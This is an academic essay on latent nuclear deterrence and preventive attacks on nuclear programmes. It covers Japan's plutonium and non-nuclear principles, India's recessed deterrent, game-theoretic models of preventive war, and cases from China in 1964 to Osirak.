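Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and in 1998 signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work as well as check declared material. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 2025. Japan's plutonium accounts are detailed enough to show small discrepancies. That year, the operators of its reprocessing facilities could not account for 3.2 kilograms of plutonium, less than half of one bomb's worth. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement errors or from powder sticking to equipment.

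In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The principles are government policy, so a cabinet can reinterpret them more easily than it could change a treaty or a law.

Japan's conduct has not always matched this record. Sato privately called the principles "nonsense". According to Samuels and Schoff, Japanese governments also for decades ignored the possibility that American ships and aircraft were bringing nuclear weapons into the country. They also judge that the plutonium stock far exceeds any plausible civilian need. The government promised in 2018 to reduce it, but the total has barely changed. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, an analysis for Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, complains that the official data have combined the two operators'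 holdings since the figures for the end of 2022, which makes it harder to see how much is held where.

By Fuhrmann's definition, Japan has a restrained programme rather than a weapons programme, since there is no sign that its leaders have decided to build a bomb. A suspicious neighbour could still notice that Japan has more plutonium than it can use and didn't always enforce its rule about foreign weapons.

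### What Japanese officials have wanted the option for

In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had his government's lawyers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the Cabinet Research Office secretly commissioned a report, which four academics wrote between 1968 and 1970, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture*. They concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs without great technical or financial difficulty, but that doing so would be politically unwise. Japan's Defense Agency studied the question again in 1995 and also opposed acquiring nuclear weapons.

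Some writers have taken the first of these reports as evidence that Sato's government wanted to preserve a weapons capability. Kurosaki, who re-examined the report in 2015, questions that reading. His doubt is reasonable, because a government can commission a study of an option without having adopted it as policy. A 1969 foreign ministry paper is more direct evidence, since it proposed that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

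In a 1971 memorandum, Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, gave the clearest account of the purpose of this potential. Kubo did not want a Japanese bomb, because he thought that Japan was too small and crowded to come out ahead in a nuclear exchange and that adversaries would not believe it would use such weapons. But he wanted Japan to be able to build them at any time, so that the United States would worry about proliferation and keep protecting it. He therefore meant the capability to influence Washington more than Moscow or Beijing.

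Later politicians have spoken more openly of deterring enemies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011 threatened Japan's nuclear industry, Satoshi Morimoto, who became defence minister in 2012, argued for keeping nuclear power as the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, wanted to keep the commercial reactors because they would let Japan produce a warhead quickly. These statements show that some Japanese leaders believe in latent deterrence, but they are not evidence that it has affected other countries.

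### Whether it has deterred anyone

No state has attacked Japan since 1945. If no state expected to gain from attacking it, B in the earlier inequality was negative and peace did not depend on deterrence. Kubo himself saw "no probable threats" to Japan in 1971.

The most obvious deterrent to anyone who wanted to attack Japan would be its alliance with the United States. The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and keeps tens of thousands of troops there. The American air base at Misawa is only about 30 kilometres from Rokkasho. An attacker would face American retaliation long before any Japanese bomb was ready. Japan also has capable conventional forces, and an invader would have to cross the sea.

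The best way to separate these explanations would be to examine records from Beijing, Moscow or Pyongyang. If leaders considered using force against Japan and mentioned a future Japanese bomb as a reason not to, that would be evidence that Japan's latent capability deterred them. If they discussed only American forces, the records would favour the alliance explanation. If the records contained no plan to attack, there would have been nothing to deter.

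Without such records, one could compare Japan with American allies, such as the Philippines, that have the same protection but no enrichment or reprocessing plants. Chinese coast guard ships have put pressure on both countries over disputed territory at sea. Latency has not prevented that kind of pressure on Japan, but the stakes in a coast guard patrol are low, so this doesn't refute Fuhrmann's theory. One could also check whether a rival's behaviour changed when Japan opened a new plant, as long as the alliance had not changed at the same time.

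Japanese politicians have occasionally threatened, more or less openly, that Japan could build nuclear weapons, but these threats do not seem to have deterred China or North Korea from arming. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, then in opposition, reminded his hosts in Beijing that Japan could go nuclear if it had to. China has since expanded its own arsenal. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the foreign minister, Taro Aso, also pointed to Japan's option. North Korea has since carried out five more tests. However, stopping a rival from arming is harder than stopping it from invading, and neither man was speaking for a government that had decided to build a bomb.

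The evidence is better for the effect that Kubo wanted. In 1964 and 1965 Sato let the Americans know that Japan might want nuclear weapons. In 1965 he also asked the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for a promise of nuclear support in a war with China, and received it. Some historians suspect that Sato never seriously wanted a bomb and was only bargaining. In 2006, soon after North Korea's test, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed in Tokyo that the United States would use the full range of its forces to protect Japan. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan has repeatedly reconsidered its options after a change in regional security and then accepted American reassurance.

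Washington had other reasons to reassure Japan, including its bases there, so even this evidence is inconclusive. But it complicates the rival explanations, because if latency helped keep the alliance strong, and the alliance deterred China, then latency contributed indirectly to Japan's safety. China has sometimes had reason to accept the alliance. In secret talks with Zhou Enlai in 1971, Henry Kissinger argued that the American presence kept Japan from arming on its own.

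### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Japan's restraint has become less certain since Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. *Japan Faces a New Nuclear Dilemma* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that she wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep its promises not to possess or make nuclear weapons, but thought the ban on letting them into the country was unrealistic because Japan relied on American nuclear protection. In November 2025 survivors of the atomic bombings and other groups protested outside parliament against her criticism of the policy.

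Japan's government is revising its three main security documents and plans to finish by the end of 2026. In June the junior party in the ruling coalition asked for a "realistic review" of the ban on nuclear weapons entering the country, and since July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has called for discussion of nuclear policy "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the government was leaning towards keeping all three principles but adding an exception for emergencies, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The idea comes from Katsuya Okada, a foreign minister from a different party, who told parliament in 2010 that if Japan could not be safe unless an American ship carrying nuclear weapons called at its ports, the government of the day would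 have to decide and explain itself to the public. Officials are also considering removing a mention of the principles from the rules on arms exports, according to UA.News's *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*.

These proposals concern American weapons and would leave in place Japan's promises not to possess or make its own. They might make a Japanese bomb less likely, because a government that can invite in American nuclear forces has less need for its own. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, argued in August that a port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China (The Japan Times, *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China*, 2026).

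*Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who instead sees the debate as an attempt to dismantle Japan's postwar limits on nuclear weapons. The Peace Foundation, a South Korean institute, also raised concern, writing in the news outlet Pressian (2026) that Takaichi was leaving room for nuclear weapons. The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026), written for Korean Americans, described the proposed exception as the end of a 59-year taboo.

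Japan's ability to build a bomb hardly changed during this period, so these must be reactions to its apparent intentions. That fits Fuhrmann's emphasis on restraint. But Chinese state media also have political reasons to present Japan as a threat, and an article in Global Times is poor evidence of what Chinese military planners expect. If the planners did come to expect a Japanese bomb in any case, Japan's latency would protect it less.

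### India's recessed deterrent

India went much further than Japan. In May 1974 its scientists exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The government called the test a peaceful explosion and did not build an arsenal afterwards. Pakistan, which had begun its own programme after losing a war to India in 1971, later enriched uranium at Kahuta, a plant that India considered attacking. By about 1990 both countries could probably assemble at least a few weapons, and neither admitted to having any.

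In India, civilian atomic scientists held the plutonium cores, defence laboratories held the explosive assemblies and the air force had the aircraft. In a crisis, the prime minister could order them to bring these together. An adversary that knew this would have to expect a nuclear response even though no finished weapon existed. Indian strategists, including Jasjit Singh, a retired air force officer, called this posture recessed deterrence. In 1993, the American analyst George Perkovich recommended a similar arrangement to India and Pakistan, which he called non-weaponised deterrence.

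The arrangement let India avoid some of the diplomatic penalties of an open arsenal, and it gave soldiers little chance to use a weapon without permission. But it depended heavily on secrecy. Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, accepts that the risk of accidental or unauthorised use is very low while weapons are unassembled, but argues that such a force can survive an attack only if the enemy does not know where the components are.

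India's 1974 test gave Pakistan's leaders another reason to want a bomb, and recessed deterrence did not stop them from seeking one. It also did not stop Pakistan from supporting the insurgency that broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989. The strongest claim for recessed deterrence concerns the crisis that followed.

### The dispute over 1990

In early 1990 Indian and Pakistani leaders exchanged threats over Kashmir, and many people feared a fourth war between the two countries. Three years later the American journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that the crisis had nearly become nuclear. In his account, Pakistan moved its main tank units to the border and secretly put its nuclear weapons on alert, and the Bush administration became convinced that a nuclear exchange was close.

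The political scientist Devin Hagerty disagreed in *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia* (1995). He accepted that war had been possible, but found little evidence for the nuclear alert Hersh had reported. He thought both governments had been careful because neither knew how many weapons the other had or where they were, so neither could be confident of destroying them all in a first strike. Each also knew that even a few surviving bombs could kill an unacceptable number of people.

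Hagerty's best evidence is a comparison of 1990 with 1987, when a large Indian military exercise called Brasstacks brought the two countries close to war. In a later book, *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation*, he attributes the 1987 danger partly to Pakistan's nuclear capability still being nascent. By 1990 both sides knew that a war could become nuclear, and he finds that they acted more cautiously. Comparing the same two rivals three years apart controls for factors such as geography and the history of the dispute. But both countries had changed governments since 1987, and their officials had learned from the earlier scare. The United States had also become involved, sending its deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals in May 1990. Any of these changes could have made the two sides more careful.

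It is also unclear how close either government came to choosing war. *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia*, a later study, describes the crisis as a combination of actions, statements and perceptions over four months. If neither side ever planned to attack, fear of nuclear weapons cannot have reversed a decision to do so, although it may have kept them from making such plans.

Fetter grants that nuclear fear may have prevented a war in 1990, but he objects to Hagerty's conclusion that the case supports optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons. He points out that NASA launched the Space Shuttle successfully twenty-four times before it lost Challenger, and that those successes had not shown the shuttle to be safe.

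Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each crisis has the same independent chance r of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through n crises peacefully is then (1 − r)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, n peaceful crises rule out only values of r above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

One peaceful crisis rules out only a risk above 95%, and ten rule out only a risk above 26%. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take about 300. Case studies can add information about how close each crisis came to war, but Hagerty had only two.

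Fetter also doubts that secrecy has the effect Hagerty describes. An enemy that cannot see a force may underestimate it and take more risks. American officers planned pre-emptive strikes on the Soviet Union even though they expected some Soviet weapons to survive, so uncertainty about success doesn't prevent such planning. Secrecy also prevents the outside scrutiny that might reveal a programme's mistakes. When the Soviet Union secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, for example, its forces failed to camouflage the launch sites properly.

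In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and the two armies fought for weeks. Sagan (2001) observed that many analysts, especially in those two countries, had expected nuclear weapons to reduce or even end the risk of war between them. Since tested weapons did not prevent this limited war, it is hard to be sure that unassembled ones prevented a larger war in 1990.

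### Whether a weapon in parts is still latent

Under a strict definition, a state remains latent until it finishes a weapon, so India may have been latent in 1990. Scholars have dated its entry into the nuclear club anywhere from 1974 to 1998. The 1998 tests show how little work remained by then. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 May.

An enemy might need to defeat Japan within a year to stop it from building a bomb. An enemy of India would have had to win within days, or find and destroy all the components at the start. If it missed some, it could have faced a nuclear strike in the same war. Delay is the main weakness of latent deterrence, and a state that can assemble a bomb within days almost eliminates it.

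A recessed deterrent also changes what a state can threaten. Japan can still use deterrence by proliferation, offering to stay unarmed if it is left alone. India could gain little from that offer in 1990, because its rivals already assumed it could use nuclear weapons in a war. Like an armed state, it had to rely on their fear that it would use them.

In this respect, India in 1990 was closer to Israel than to Japan. If recessed deterrence did restrain India and Pakistan, that would show that a state can keep its bombs in pieces and retain some of their deterrent effect, but not that it can deter with a bomb it still has to design and build while its enemies have months to stop it.

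## Why and when states attack a weapons programme before it succeeds

States that have had months or years to stop a rival's nuclear programme have usually not attacked it. An attack is expensive and risky, and the two governments could in principle reach a settlement instead. To explain preventive attacks, we therefore have to explain why governments sometimes fail to settle, as well as why one of them might want to fight.

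### Why a deal usually exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose two states both want something worth 1, such as territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the stronger has an 80% chance of taking all of it, and the war destroys 0.1 worth of each side's resources. Fighting is then worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than fighting, because they share the 0.2 that the war would have destroyed.

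The fact that one side expected to gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. The stronger state in this example would gain from fighting, but it could gain more from a deal. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. Governments may hide what they know about their own strength, or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a deal.

Japan's war with Russia in 1904 shows how hidden knowledge can lead to war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia might have compromised if it had known this too, but it had no reason to take Japan's word, and Japan would have helped Russia defeat it by explaining its plan of attack. Similarly, a latent state could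 prove that bombing would fail by revealing where it keeps its spare centrifuges, but the enemy would then know where to bomb. Doubt about hidden weapons also helped cause the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### A promise that a rising state cannot keep

Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. This problem can arise even when both governments know everything about each other.

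Consider two periods, with something worth 1 at stake in each. A state sees its rival growing stronger and has to decide whether to attack. Let p now stand for its chance of winning a war today, p′ for its chance if it waits, c for what a war would cost it, and d for the weight it gives the later period. The winner of a war today takes everything in both periods, so attacking is worth

p(1 + d) − c.

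If the state holds back, the most its rival can offer today is everything, which is worth 1. In the later period the rival will be stronger, and it can cut its offer until the declining state would only just rather accept than fight. Fighting at that point would be worth p′ − c, so the declining state can count on no more than that. Peace is worth at most 1 + d(p′ − c), and the state attacks if

p(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p′ − c).

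If p = 0.8, c = 0.1 and d = 1 (the later period counts as much as the present one), attacking is worth 1.5 to the state. If waiting would cut its chance of winning to 0.4, the best peace on offer is worth 1.3, so it attacks. If the chance would fall only to 0.65, peace is worth up to 1.55, so a deal is possible. The rival would have to give up at least 0.95 of what is at stake today, but it would still do better than in a war.

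Even in the case that ends in war, there is a deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose the rival would also lose 0.1 by going to war. If the declining state received 0.8 in each period, it would have 1.6 in total, more than the 1.5 it expects from attacking. The rival would have 0.4, more than the 0.3 it expects if it has to fight now. But once the rival has grown stronger, the declining state would accept as little as 0.3 rather than go to war, so the rival would gain by cutting the declining state's share from 0.8 to 0.3. Both governments can see this in advance, and no court or police force could hold the rival to the original terms.

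As Fearon points out, a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. It does not have to believe its rival is unusually greedy or untrustworthy, since almost any government would use the extra strength once it had it.

The condition is easier to interpret when rearranged:

d(p − p′) > (1 − p) + c(1 − d).

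The left side is the loss from waiting. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rival can offer today beyond the share the state could expect to win by force. If d is 1, the cost of war drops out, because the state either bears that cost today or loses the same amount later, when its rival can exploit its reluctance to fight. In the example, any fall of more than 0.2 in the state's chance of winning leads to war, however large the cost of war.

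A government that cares less about the future is less likely to attack. With d = 0.5, attacking is worth 1.1 and the best peace is worth 1.15, even if the chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4. Because short-sighted leaders give little weight to the future, a bomb that doesn't exist yet is unlikely to deter them, but they are also less inclined to attack to prevent one.

These results depend on details of the bargaining. Fearon assumes that the rising side makes the later demands and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives that saving to the declining side instead. This change alone raises the declining side's best peace in the example from 1.3 to 1.5, which equals the value of attacking. Powell also assumes that war destroys a fixed share of everything at stake, so the loss still matters to a very patient state. If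 war destroyed 20% of the value, such a state would attack only if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell concludes that shifts in power cause war when they are large and rapid. He measures the change between one round of bargaining and the next against what the two sides would save by staying at peace. A rival that grows slowly can make up for each small change with a concession at the time, but if it grows suddenly, no concession it can offer today will compensate the other state for what it stands to lose.

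History only partly supports this logic. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised that, once stronger, it would stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk a war that had other causes.

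### What changes when the threat is a bomb

A nuclear weapon looks like the kind of sudden shift that Powell describes. A country may take twenty years to build up its army and economy, but going from no bomb to a first bomb can take months, and its enemies may know roughly when to expect it. Some scholars doubt that the shift is large. The political scientist John Mueller, for example, has argued that the spread of nuclear weapons has had very limited consequences. If a bomb only protects its owner from invasion, a rival that never planned to invade loses little. The value of p′ is a political judgement, so governments can assess the same programme differently.

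Powell describes another motive, the expense of deterrence, which does not depend on a sudden shift. Deterring an armed neighbour requires paying for troops, aircraft and missile defences year after year. A government may decide that one war would cost less in the long run, even if it is confident that it could deter a nuclear neighbour.

The two-period model makes attack look more attractive than it usually is, because it assumes the winner settles the matter for good. Bombing a nuclear plant may only delay the programme. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns that an attack can also drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Suppose an attack stops the programme with probability s, and if it fails, the attacker later ends up in the weak position it feared. With p = 0.8, p′ = 0.4, c = 0.1 and d = 1, attacking is worth 1 + 0.5s and the best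 peace is still worth 1.3, so the state should attack only if s is above 0.6.

Fuhrmann's advice to latent states makes sense in these terms. Dispersed plants and surviving engineers lower s, and restraint raises p′ by making a bomb seem less likely. But neither dispersal nor restraint helps against a rival that is sure the latent state will build a bomb and thinks it can destroy the programme.

A rising state can also give away some of its future strength. European powers that had gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. Fearon takes this as evidence that a state may rationally limit its own growth to avoid an attack. A latent state can limit its growth by shipping its enriched uranium abroad or, like Libya, letting others take away its centrifuges.

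### How often states have attacked

The eighteen cases of serious consideration between 1942 and 2000 come from the dataset used in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which studies when governments attack nuclear plants or seriously consider it. The number of attacks depends on what one counts. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons, but many of these were repeated raids in the same conflict. For example, British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied aircraft bombed it in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water to Germany in 1944.

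The pre-2000 attacks that Fuhrmann describes fall into five groups by attacker and target: the Allies against Germany, Iran against Iraq in 1980, Israel against Iraq in 1981, Iraq against Iran from 1984, and the United States, later with Britain, against Iraq in the 1990s. If the dataset groups its cases this way, fewer than a third of its eighteen cases led to an attack.

Most of these attackers were already fighting the target, and a government at war already faces most of the consequences that usually discourage a preventive attack. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during a wider campaign against Iranian industry. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War of 1991, and struck again in 1993 and 1998 after disputes over inspections. Before 2000 only Israel, in 1981, bombed a nuclear plant without warning outside a wider war. It did so again in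 Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in a war that lasted twelve days (L'Orient Today, 2025).

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider attacking it, when the two states had fought violently before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests were far apart. Their estimate for past violence is nearly three times its standard error, and other researchers obtained the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that a different model or dataset would give the same result.

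Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, even though Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was one of the last Arab governments to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks Israel held back partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed, had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973.

The finding about autocracy is harder to interpret. Every non-nuclear state that Fuhrmann lists as attacked was undemocratic, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India also considered building a bomb or built one. He suggests that outsiders expect autocrats to be less predictable because no legislature or court restrains them. However, Australia, Britain and France were allies of the United States, the country best able to bomb them. India was not a US ally and had a bitter enemy next door, but that enemy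 was weaker. Alliances and military strength, rather than democracy, might explain much of why these four states were not attacked.

In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. Governments accepted serious consequences to prevent a bomb that seemed dangerous enough. This counts against latent deterrence, which relies on the threat of a response that is usually later and less certain than ordinary retaliation.

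But Fuhrmann himself cites expected military costs as part of the reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea. The two claims are compatible if danger mainly determines whether a government considers an attack and cost mainly determines whether it goes ahead. With about eighteen cases, and only a few attacks among them, it is much easier to detect the effect of danger than to rule out an effect of cost. The dataset also includes only plans that later became known, and a government that rejected an attack early because of the cost may have left little trace.

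Whether a state attacks also depends on whether it can destroy the programme. Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it could not have destroyed the programme alone. Even the Soviet Union asked for American help when it considered attacking South Africa's enrichment plant, but did not get it. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel bombed them. Fuhrmann contrasted them with Iran, where an attacker would have to hit half a dozen sites and would be much less likely to succeed.

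Building a bomb does not completely remove the risk of being attacked. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants in 1969, five years after China's first test. Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1991, but none came close to hitting it. Governments have been willing to consider attacking armed states as well as latent ones, though Fuhrmann agrees that attacking an armed state is potentially more dangerous.

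### What leaders believe

Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that the beliefs of individual leaders explain when a government chooses preventive force. A country's history of war and type of government change slowly, so they do not easily explain why one president wants to bomb a programme and the next does not. According to Georgia Tech, where Whitlark teaches, she became interested in the subject because she was puzzled that the United States had used force against Iraq but not its neighbour Iran, and that Israel had bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 but had not attacked Iran either.

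Whitlark uses archives to compare how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers dealt with programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. Several comparisons are between successive leaders who faced the same programme, such as John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson on China, and George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton on North Korea. This holds the countries, and much of their history, constant. According to the podcast Machiavelli in the Ivory Tower, in its introduction to an interview with her, she also concentrates on beliefs that leaders held before taking office. Otherwise a researcher could infer a leader's belief from the decision it is supposed to explain.

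However, the programmes also advanced over time. When Johnson decided what to do about China's programme, it was further along than it had been under Kennedy, and he also had the Vietnam War and an election to consider. With so few leaders to compare, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from their beliefs and how much from timing.

Whitlark's argument fits the bargaining model better than it may seem to, because nobody can observe p′ in advance. A leader who thinks a nuclear-armed rival can be deterred like any other will expect a small fall, while one who thinks the rival will become reckless will expect a large one. Two such leaders could face the same facts and make the same calculation, yet disagree about whether to attack. A latent state's policy may therefore satisfy one foreign leader but not the next.

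### China in 1963 and 1964

In the early 1960s officials in Washington feared that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power. Kennedy was deeply worried and seriously considered using force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

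Johnson became president that November. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify a politically damaging or militarily risky attack. In September Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, but they left open the possibility of bombing the plants if a war began for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

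The advisers in effect judged that p′ was close to p. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and expected to go on deterring China. The advisers also had reason to doubt that bombing would work for long, since China would keep its scientists and could rebuild. After the test, American knowledge of the programme turned out to have been poor. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium from a plant that the analysts thought was not yet producing enough. An attack aimed at plutonium production would have missed the plant that supplied the first bomb.

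China's latency seems to have had almost nothing to do with the decision. China was building a bomb as fast as it could, so it had no restraint to offer, and it could not yet threaten a nuclear response. But it had a large army and had shown in Korea that it would fight American troops. It could also hope for some Soviet support, even though the alliance was breaking down. A country with the same army and no nuclear programme would have had the same protection and would have given the Americans less reason to attack.

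### Kahuta in the 1980s

India came closer to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued an attack in 1982 and 1984, and her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, did so again in 1986–87. Fuhrmann reports that both wanted to act jointly with Israel, and that Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike, which India called off at the last minute.

India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared diplomatic consequences. One Indian official worried that "the international community would condemn us". India also had to consider the risk of a wider war, which Fuhrmann thinks an attack might well have started. Pakistan could have responded by bombing Indian nuclear plants, as its officials considered doing during the crisis of 1984. India's main nuclear research centre is at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, so a successful raid there could have spread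 radioactive material over a city of millions.

In 1981, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory studied a possible Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear power station near Karachi, according to declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (2025). They found that a hole in the reactor could release enough radioactive iodine to cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer. Bombing Kahuta would have carried less of this risk, because an enrichment plant contains none of the intensely radioactive waste that builds up in a reactor. But if India bombed Kahuta, it could not be sure that Pakistan would retaliate against an equally safe target.

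This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on latency, though the two are easy to confuse. India was vulnerable because Pakistan could threaten its reactors at Trombay with ordinary aircraft and bombs, even without the ability to build a nuclear weapon. In 1982 and 1984, this danger and the prospect of a conventional war probably mattered much more than a Pakistani bomb that did not yet exist.

Latency may have mattered more by 1987. If Indian leaders believed Pakistan might have the bomb, they had to consider that it could respond to an attack on Kahuta with nuclear weapons, and that possibility could have deterred them. During the Brasstacks crisis that January, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. The interview did not appear until March, after the worst of the crisis, so it can't explain India's restraint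 in January, though Indian intelligence may have reached a similar conclusion without it.

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January. Neither has to rely on the other's goodwill, because each could retaliate against the other's plants. The agreement removed one possible cause of war, but US intelligence still put the chance of a war between them during the 1990s at 20%, according to the National Security Archive. In a 1989 report, the State Department described a high risk that a miscalculation could lead to a nuclear exchange.

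### Yongbyon in 1994

The crisis over North Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants. These suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1994 it began unloading fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, and the fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The US defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan prepared to bomb the site. He later said that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

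American planners were fairly confident that they could destroy the reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, but they were much more worried about what would follow. Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected hundreds of thousands of military casualties in the first three months of a war. South Korea had considered raiding the site on its own as early as 1991, but it would have suffered most from the retaliation. In June 1994, while President Clinton was considering whether to send more troops, former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and returned with an offer to freeze the programme.

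Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down the reactor and stopped reprocessing. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and arranged for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea let inspectors seal and watch the spent fuel but did not have to send it abroad until later.

North Korea's artillery would probably have been enough to discourage an attack even if nobody had suspected it of having a bomb. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two weapons, which may have added to the caution, but the casualty estimates that dominated the debate were for a conventional war. Latency mattered more in the negotiations, because without the plutonium in its spent fuel, North Korea would have had little to offer in exchange for oil and reactors. Its artillery made an attack dangerous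 enough to give the negotiations time to succeed.

The freeze also reduced the commitment problem, since it stopped North Korea from adding to its plutonium while the two sides carried out the rest of the deal. But the plutonium already in the spent fuel stayed in the country. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, reprocessed the fuel and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

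## Iraq 1981 and Syria 2007: strikes on a single reactor

By deterring a strike, North Korea's artillery gave negotiators time to deal with Yongbyon. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were less able to retaliate, and each was relying for plutonium on one reactor that had not yet started up. Israel bombed both reactors. Syria never rebuilt, but Iraq spent the next decade on a secret nuclear programme much larger than the one Israel had attacked.

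### What Osirak could produce

Iraq first asked France for a gas-cooled graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. It could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a materials-testing reactor, which became known as Osirak. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

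Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Its fuel was 93% uranium-235, so the 12 kilograms that France delivered in 1980 contained less than one kilogram of uranium-238, from which plutonium forms. Technicians would have had to place extra uranium in or around the core to absorb spare neutrons, and a reactor moderated by ordinary water has few of them.

Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made this way. The last column below shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

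| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, without a uranium blanket around the core | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | 10 kg | 10 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 4 months |

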